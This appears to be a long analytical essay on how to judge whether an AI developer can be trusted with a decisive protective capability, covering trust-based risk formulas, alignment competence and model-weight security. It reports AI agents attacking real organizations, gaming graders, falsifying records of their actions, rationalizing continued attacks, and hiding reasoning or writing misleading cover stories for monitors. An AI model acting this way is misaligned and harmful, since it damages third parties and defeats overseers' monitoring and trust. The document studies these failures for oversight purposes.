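Leads in 2026 are much shorter. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability and records which released model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. After that, up to June 2026, 17 models led for less than 100 days each, with a median lead of about seven weeks. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* explains that leads close because one laboratory releases an advance and the others work out what it did and copy it.

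These figures somewhat understate how far ahead a company can be. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for 98 more, so the company was ahead for over six months. Epoch AI also cannot count the stronger models that companies keep in-house.

Models that anyone can download are further behind, and the four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions but 8–10 months on those with private questions, which are harder to train for and so may be better evidence. Even ten months is less than half of what Yudkowsky wanted.

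If the 2017 standard is a strict requirement, it rules out everybody. Some planners have settled for less. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes advice for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The planners admit that their advice "doesn't ensure a high degree of safety" and that the most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. Yudkowsky stopped believing that any realistic lead would be long enough. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* he said that a handful of coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building a lethal AGI "3 months or 2 years later", and that major governments couldn't either unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

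A fast takeoff would make a seven-week lead more valuable, but people would still have only seven weeks to check whether the AI was aligned. Assessors should treat the lead as one factor in the chance of success rather than as a pass-or-fail test. They should also ask whether an agreement among developers could provide enough time for these checks, since no developer has enough alone.

### A rule for deciding

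A list of criteria leaves open how good is good enough. Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, offered a classic answer by treating trust as a bet. One of his examples is a London banker who agreed by telephone, with no contract, to advance £200,000 so that a Norwegian shipowner could get a ship out of a repair yard before the weekend. The banker knew what he might lose and roughly what he might gain in future business. What he had to guess was the chance that the shipowner would repay. Coleman, a sociologist, wrote P for the chance that the other party is trustworthy, L for the loss if they are not and G for the gain if they are. It is rational to trust them if

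P/(1 − P) > L/G.

To apply this to protective AI, let q be the background danger, meaning the chance of catastrophe if the actor does not get the capability. If it does get it, there are three possible results:

- With probability s, the actor protects the world successfully and the danger is gone.
- With probability h, it causes a catastrophe itself, because it loses control of the AI, lets someone steal it or abuses it.
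- Otherwise it makes no difference, perhaps because it acts too late, and the background danger q remains.

The total risk after entrusting the actor is therefore

h + (1 − s − h)q.

Entrusting it is worthwhile only if this is less than q. Multiplying out and cancelling q from both sides leaves h − sq − hq < 0, which rearranges to h(1 − q) < sq, or

h/s < q/(1 − q).

This applies Coleman's rule to AI. If the actor succeeds, the risk of catastrophe falls from q to 0, so the gain is q. If it causes a catastrophe, the risk rises from q to 1, so the loss is 1 − q. When q is 20%, the limit is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the actor must be more than four times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one.

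### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an assessor thinks an actor is 90% likely to meet each of the five criteria, independently. The chance that it meets all five is then 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Suppose also that an actor that meets all five protects successfully 80% of the time, and that any shortfall leads to catastrophe 30% of the time. The middle column of this table follows from these assumptions, and the right-hand column shows a slightly better actor.

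| | 90% likely to meet each criterion | 95% likely to meet each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting all five | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Chance of causing a catastrophe (h) | 0.123 | 0.068 |
| Chance of protecting successfully (s) | 0.472 | 0.619 |
| h/s (limit 0.25 when q is 0.2) | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Total risk if entrusted | 20.4% | 13.0% |

The 90% actor narrowly fails, because entrusting it would raise the total risk from 20% to 20.4%. The 95% actor passes easily. The dividing line is about 90.3% for each criterion, and nobody can measure trustworthiness that precisely, so the assessor does not know whether the 90% actor really falls below it. Coleman pointed out that people look for information to move their estimate away from the point where the decision could go either way. An assessor with a limited budget should likewise investigate the borderline actors first.

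The longer a list of conditions, the less likely they are all to hold. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* counts eight conditions in Google's safety plan of April 2025, any of which could make the whole plan fail if false. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, there would be a 43% chance that all eight held.

The bar also depends heavily on the background danger. With the other assumptions unchanged, it moves like this:

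| Background danger (q) | Limit on h/s | How likely the actor must be to meet each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 97.4% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 94.9% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 90.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 77.1% |

An actor that wants power therefore has a motive to exaggerate the danger. The exaggeration may be sincere, since people who found AI companies to save the world tend to believe it is in danger. The roadmap for a company with a short lead already includes the argument that the company would proceed at substantial risk in some situations because the risks from elsewhere are higher. That could be correct, but q should be estimated by someone who doesn't benefit from a high estimate.

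An actor can also pass when the total risk is still high. If the background danger were 50%, an actor 80% likely to meet each criterion would pass, but the total risk would be 47%. An assessor who got that result should look hard for another option.

The inputs also depend on the type of protective act. If an actor only proposes software patches that maintainers can reject, a shortfall will very rarely cause a catastrophe, so h is tiny. But s is also small, because patching some software removes only a little of the danger. An actor that plans to disable other projects by force might remove far more of the danger, but if its mistakes provoked a war, they would be far more dangerous than the example's 30% allows.

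### Minimum standards instead of averages

Averaging an actor's scores on the criteria would be simpler, but it can rank actors in the wrong order. Compare the actor that is 90% likely to meet each of the five criteria with one that is certain to meet four and 55% likely to meet the fifth, which might be security. The second actor has the higher average, 91%, but it is less likely to meet all five, at 55% against 59%, and entrusting it would raise the total risk to 22%.

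The average misleads because it lets an actor's strengths offset weaknesses that those strengths do nothing to fix. Excellent alignment research does not stop someone from stealing a model, and may even make the stolen model more useful. Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), who study how statisticians combine indicators such as those for regional well-being, call this property compensability. An ordinary average allows full compensation, the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) allows partial compensation, and some methods allow none. The geometric mean gives the two actors here 90% and about 89%, which at least puts them in the right order.

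Real scorecards have the same problem. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic came first with an overall score of 2.66, where 3.0 is a B, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. It earned a B+ for information sharing and a B for governance and accountability, but a D+ for existential safety, the domain closest to the question of who could hold a decisive capability. OpenAI also got a D+ in that domain, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The overall scores show which company was ahead, but not that all nine were weakest in existential safety.

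The grades are rough evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. A company that does good safety work but discloses little about it would score badly. Still, a D+ in one domain should prompt an assessor to investigate that domain, whatever the grades in the other five.

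So each criterion needs its own minimum, and an actor that misses one should fail regardless of its other scores. Meeting every minimum is not enough, though. If the minimums were set at 90%, the 90% actor would meet all of them, but the assessor would still have to reject it under the rule. Checking the minimums is quick, so it makes sense to do that first and then estimate h and s for the remaining actors.

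Sometimes a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another because it would catch the same failure. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* favors plans with alternative routes to success for this reason. Accountability can make up for weak internal governance, for example, because a court or regulator might stop an abusive executive when the company's own checks fail. Suppose that either internal governance or accountability is enough by itself, and that each is still 90% likely to work. Then both fail only 1% of the time, the chance that everything holds rises from 59% to 72%, and h/s falls to about 0.14, so the actor that narrowly failed now passes comfortably.

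That result holds only if the outside check still works once the company has a decisive capability. Otherwise the backup exists only on paper.

### Where the rule can go wrong

The rule treats all catastrophes as equally bad, but some people would consider a permanent dictatorship worse than an engineered pandemic that killed many people but left the survivors free. If a catastrophe caused by the actor were k times as bad as one from the background danger, the limit would become q/(k − q). With q at 0.2 and k at 2, the limit falls from 0.25 to 0.11, and the 95% actor, which had passed easily, now barely passes. An assessor who is particularly worried about tyranny should therefore demand much more than the basic calculation suggests.

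The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a careless chief executive may neglect security, alignment and governance all at once. If the five criteria always held or failed together, an actor that was 90% likely to meet each would also be 90% likely to meet all of them, and it would pass easily. In this respect, assuming independence is too pessimistic. But it also overstates how much backups help. If a company has captured its regulator, internal and external checks will fail together, so the external ones add almost nothing.

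The calculation also holds q fixed, although rivals would react to the choice. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models a race in which developers can sacrifice safety for speed, and a disaster would hurt all of them. Under most conditions, the race is at least as dangerous, and often more so, when a small lead raises the chance of winning by more. Developers compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but sacrifice more safety if they learn that they are close. When even a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning, disaster is more likely if everyone's capabilities are public than if they are private.

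Openly entrusting one actor with a decisive capability could therefore frighten its closest rivals into taking more risks and persuade distant ones to give up. Entrusting the 95% actor would still reduce the total risk unless the danger from others rose above about 42%. The 90% actor has no such margin, but it would just pass if its selection calmed the race enough to lower that danger from 20% to 19%.

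Finally, "not trusting" can take many forms. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, criticized Coleman's model because the game ends when someone decides not to trust, whereas in practice people can insure themselves, go to court or monitor the other party. In James's alternative model, an employer can either trust a worker or pay to monitor them. Monitoring always makes the worker more likely to do the job, but it does not catch every shirker.

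The value of q should therefore be the risk under the best available alternative, which may be much lower than the risk of doing nothing. Suppose the actor could do the same protective work with a weaker model while several evaluators supervised it, and that this would reduce the total risk to 10%. Entrusting the 95% actor with the full capability would leave the risk at 13%. That is lower than the risk of doing nothing, but the assessor should still choose the supervised version.

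## Judging whether the actor can align its own AI

No developer has solved alignment. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Companies differ in how well they cope with the lack of a solution, so an assessor has to compare them on that.

An organization is competent at alignment if it can find misbehavior in its models, trace the cause in their training, correct it, and hold a model back when it can't. Outsiders can look for signs of each ability, but most of these signs are easy to confuse with things that take less effort and don't demonstrate the ability.

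| Ability | Good sign | Weaker evidence that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misbehavior | The developer discovers its own incidents quickly, before the victims do | A long risk report about tests the developer chose itself |
| Tracing the cause | Its researchers can produce the misbehavior by changing the training | A plausible story based on the model's own explanation |
| Correcting it | Later models do better on tests they were not trained for | A patch for the exact case that made the news |
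| Holding a model back | The developer delays a release or training run at a real cost | A model that stays private for commercial or research reasons |

The staff and computing power an actor devotes to alignment are also signs of whether it can align its AI, though companies can describe them loosely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which is useful work but mostly not alignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises "significantly more" computing power for monitoring its models but gives no number. An assessor should ask what share of researchers and chips goes to alignment, and whether that share rises as models get stronger.

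In 2026, models from at least four developers broke into real organizations' systems, mostly during security tests. These incidents are the best evidence so far of how well each developer responds when its AI misbehaves.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. By its own account, an agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, during a training run. Late that month, an internal team noticed an agent using the agents' message board and unauthorized internet access. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. The security team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, but the people leading the response did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI restarted its security tests, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board.

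The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, three days before an OpenAI alarm went off. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. By then the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting by staff and a serious response, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

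OpenAI already had automated monitors that could have helped. It used them to read many models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI had already tuned its monitoring with this incident in mind.

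OpenAI did better at tracing the cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating.

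OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitoring when its stronger models use tools in tests or training. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training agents to recognize a broken task and stop.

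OpenAI also let outsiders investigate at its offices for six days. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR took no payment. They found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. At its height, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in, although they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

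The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference matters because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings or whether its planned fixes would work, so an assessor still has only the company's own statements on those points.

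### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began its review on July 23, searched 141,006 test runs, and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

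In all three cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that builds security tests. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database of real customer or business records. Another, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The third broke into a company's application but stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

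Anthropic's quick search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, in one of some runs that the search had overlooked. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The oldest case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and preparing for an outside review helped uncover it before the review began.

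The company also had to correct its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' reasoning referred repeatedly to a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had read evidence selectively to justify continuing, and that it was reckless.

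They did the same with the model that had stopped on its own. Anthropic had cited its stopping in July as a reason for cautious optimism, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its good behavior may have been luck.

Anthropic deserves credit for testing a convenient explanation, finding it wrong and publishing the result. But the same assessment also gives several reasons to doubt its competence. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe, and its researchers could not find a single root cause. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. One set of new monitors would still have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was being done.

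Anthropic had been working on some of the likely causes for months. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. It flagged over 10% of them for problems such as letting models cheat. Anthropic admits reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and that it had accidentally trained some models on their own chain of thought, which could teach them to hide their reasoning. The company published all this only after the break-ins, but it had accepted the lost training time before anyone outside was asking.

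### Meta, Google and a shared testing firm

Irregular also tested models for other developers, which makes it possible to compare how they handled much the same problem. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, the firm said that breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came from one issue, and that it told all four companies in late July. (The Hugging Face attack was separate.)

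Meta announced on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective, so an assessor can check whether it does.

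Google waited longer to disclose its incidents. In May, its Gemini model got into three companies' systems. It stopped in each case once it identified the company as real. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed this on September 18, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Google had contacted the affected companies, and said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests. But according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure.

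| Case | How the developer found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Its own alarm, after the victim had gone public | Two days after the alarm |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Its own search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Six days after finding them |
| Anthropic, fourth case | Gathering records for METR | The month after finding it |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular | About a week after the notice |
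| Google | Notice from Irregular | About seven weeks after the notice, following a press report |

The developer's routine monitoring failed in every one of these cases to catch the model before it broke into someone's systems. The developers differed more in how they handled disclosure. Google's silence probably did little harm to the three companies it had contacted, but it kept useful information from everybody else who tests AI.

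The number of incidents a developer reports is a poor basis for ranking it, since a developer that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than a developer that searches none. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers had that many to investigate. Incidents that outsiders find are more comparable across developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own security tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. A fair comparison would still require knowing how long the institute had tested each model and on what.

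### Models that learn to please the grader

Many of these incidents seem connected to a known weakness of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behavior is made more likely. Developers want the model to learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to do whatever gets a good score.

The Hugging Face attack is an extreme example. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already got the answer to their task by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had got it. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because of that belief. The grader made no such check, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores.

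To test how much training can contribute to such behavior, Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would also tamper with its own scoring. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

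The experiment is good evidence that Anthropic can trace some kinds of misbehavior to flaws in training. An actor that had never done such work would be much more worrying. But both Anthropic and OpenAI still depend on a method they know can reward cheating. An assessor should therefore give the companies credit for understanding the flaw without assuming they have corrected it.

### Holding a model back

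A developer that cannot correct a model's misbehavior needs to be willing to stop. It may promise to do so in its safety framework, but a past pause is much better evidence that it would.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the delay as keeping an old commitment to act when capabilities outran safety. On September 1, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. A delay of a few weeks is a small sacrifice. OpenAI's decision to put a training run on hold after the Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence, because it held up the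 company's research as well as a product.

Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. That report also described a stronger unreleased system called "Model 2", which staff were using "heavily" for coding and other work. The lack of a release is weak evidence of caution, since Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company saying that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Unreleased models can also do harm, as OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

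By November the doubts inside both companies had grown. Mills's report on unreleased models drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that the strongest models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

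OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to make time for more security work. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied that the unreleased models were hard to control.

Anonymous sources who speak to a reporter are not a fair sample of staff, so we can't tell from the report how common these doubts are. But over two dozen people is a lot, and many of them had a financial interest in keeping quiet. The claim about cover stories is the most worrying for an assessor because, after the summer's incidents, both companies relied partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and these become much less useful if the model writes its reasoning to mislead them.

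### Recognizing competence without having it

An assessor who isn't an alignment researcher may be unable to tell excellent work from a good imitation. Yudkowsky described a strong version of this problem in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that paying large sums to brilliant people from other fields won't produce great alignment work, because they would not know where the real difficulties lie and neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad.

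A company could imitate real alignment work without knowing it. It could hire distinguished researchers, publish hundreds of pages and sincerely believe it was making progress while working on the wrong problems. Its chief executive might be no better than an outsider at noticing. Asking another expert helps only if the assessor can recognize a good expert, which is the same difficulty the assessor started with.

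This argument is convincing about research papers, but less so about results, which people can check without understanding the research. A developer can forecast how often its next model will break out of a specified test, or how likely it is to cause a serious incident within six months of release, and anyone can compare the forecast with what happened.

Suppose two developers each release ten models, and three of each developer's models cause a serious incident. The first developer had given each of its models a 5% chance of causing one, and the second had given each a 30% chance. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. A lower score is better. The first developer scores (3 × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05²)/10, or about 0.27, and the second scores 0.21. The first developer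 did worse than someone who knew nothing about the models and said 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Outsiders should choose the questions, because otherwise a developer could improve its score by predicting only easy things.

Judging how a developer handles incidents requires even less expertise. An assessor can look up who noticed a problem, how long that took and whether the first explanation held up. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, which would make these comparisons much easier. Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which suggests asking any developer what it changed after July 21. Anthropic, to its credit, had begun searching its records within two days.

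Outside replication helps with the questions that do need an expert. If two teams analyze the same transcripts separately, a layperson can at least see whether they agree. The Hugging Face reports were only partly separate, because OpenAI had drawn on the outsiders' findings and given them feedback before either report came out. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access for its own investigation. The assessor still has to find a capable, independent second team, but several groups with different employers are less likely to make the same convenient mistake.

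Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try, with a system powerful enough that nobody can correct a failure. This is a good objection to relying on these scores, which come from failures that people survived, in models weak enough to get caught. A model that can recognize a test might also behave well until it no longer has to. A developer could therefore have an excellent record until a disaster happens.

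So a bad record is much more informative than a good one. The competence that Anthropic and OpenAI have shown may well be enough for fixing software flaws, where maintainers can reject any patch, provided the developers keep the models contained while they work. For a decisive capability, it is hard to see how an assessor could give any of these four developers even the 90% that narrowly failed in the worked example, when their models' misbehavior repeatedly had its first consequences on strangers' systems.

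## Judging whether the actor can keep its AI from being stolen or leaked

A thief can get a trained model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs but would need to know the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights. They would also need chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words.

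Theft gives a rival the model and ends the head start that protective use depends on. If attackers had stolen the weights of Mythos in the first week of Project Glasswing, they would have had the same model as the defenders. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for the closest competitors, who are only weeks or months behind, but it could be right for a country or criminal group that could never have trained such a model.

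The copy may also have no safeguards. A thief can strip out the limits a developer trained into the model, and the developer can't monitor a copy running outside its own servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to be careful. Nobody can recall a stolen copy in the way that Anthropic can withdraw a customer's access to Mythos.

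An actor has to keep its model secure as long as the model is dangerous. An actor with a 95% chance of keeping its weights safe each year has only an 86% chance of keeping them safe for three years.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of this problem use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to bribing an engineer or sending in soldiers. It sorted attackers by their resources and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the strongest attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

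| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Strict limits on who can use the weights, through software that makes copying hard; monitoring for insider threats; elite outside teams that try to break in |
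| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run over 100 a year | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; chips that protect the weights while in use; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who enters; extremely reliable or in-house suppliers; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

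SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL4, a company has to stop trusting ordinary software and hardware for anything critical, and its researchers have to accept slower and less convenient work.

The limit on how fast data can leave relies on the weights being large. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabit per second. A great deal of text could still get through, but copying the whole model would take about 185 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were incredibly useful, while others thought they would do little to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work.

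RAND also calls for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, they would get through two layers 25% of the time, four 6% of the time and eight 0.4% of the time. But an employee whose job already takes them past five of the eight layers would have only three left to get through.

A thief can choose the easiest route, so an assessor should ask about an actor's weakest point, such as a forgotten copy of the model's weights, before asking about its strongest.

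RAND offered the levels as rough benchmarks, not as a standard that anyone could certify. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state operation. So when a company says it has reached SL4, an assessor learns what measures it uses, but much less about whether they would work.

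### Building toward SL5

In 2024, RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, is working to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and wants them to be able to switch to it within six months.

The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes defenses against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. It puts all development on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in smaller "enclaves" inside that network, each within a single building and running only approved code. Anyone who needs to move more data than an enclave's connection allows must carry it out on encrypted disks. This restriction might make it impossible to train one model across several distant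 data centers. The draft includes no measures specifically for a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out, though many of the defenses against spies would also help with that.

A company cannot add these things quickly, because buildings and chips with the right security features take years to produce. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and that commercial chipmakers do not plan for physical attacks. An assessor can therefore check now whether an actor that promises SL5 later has ordered the hardware and designed the buildings.

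Running a trained model securely is easier than training one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology, including devices that let data flow in only one direction, is already enough to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. These facilities would have fixed software and limited connections, which would suit some protective work, such as searching a large body of code for flaws and returning a short list. But the actor still has to train the model somewhere, and a thief would have reason to target the training site instead.

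Official standards are at an early stage. A workshop agenda from the US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists July talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the agency's own first draft of security recommendations for AI data centers, published in August.

### Secrets that leak without the weights

A rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies said that six Chinese companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Just Security notes that a distilled copy can keep substantial capabilities while losing some of the original's safety limits. The best protection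 is to restrict who can use the model. A model with a decisive capability would be much harder to distill if only a few vetted people could query it than if it were a public product.

Research ideas are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes what the "research closure" on Yudkowsky's list would involve in practice. It identifies 44 ways to steal such ideas. Some ideas fit in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and limits on data transfer don't stop an engineer from remembering them.

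The main proposed way to protect research ideas is compartmentalization, in which each researcher learns only what their own work requires. To protect an idea from the most capable states, a company might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. An AI company would probably struggle to impose all this while competing for researchers who could avoid it by working elsewhere. An assessor should probably assume that a company's general methods will leak within months, and focus more on how well it protects its model weights and its most dangerous findings.

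Some of those findings are dangerous even without the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 2 the US National Security Agency described undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies as a "significant threat" to encryption systems. A spy who stole a description of these discoveries, or a list of unpatched software flaws, could use it without having the model's weights.

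### Where the leading developers stand

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears able to stop a determined state from stealing its model weights. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL3). In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

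Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating. But as Faisal notes, Anthropic's own August risk report described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added in the report that no frontier developer could meet that standard. A company has little reason to invent a weakness like this, so an assessor can be fairly confident that Anthropic is below SL4 but much less sure whether it has reached SL3.

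Anthropic has also loosened its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier policy in which Anthropic expected to require protection against theft by states, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It explained that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single company, and quoted RAND on SL5 (Anthropic, 2026).

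That explanation is only partly convincing, because RAND called SL5 impossible but not SL4. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for AI that could do the work of whole research teams. Yet the policy lists this among its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

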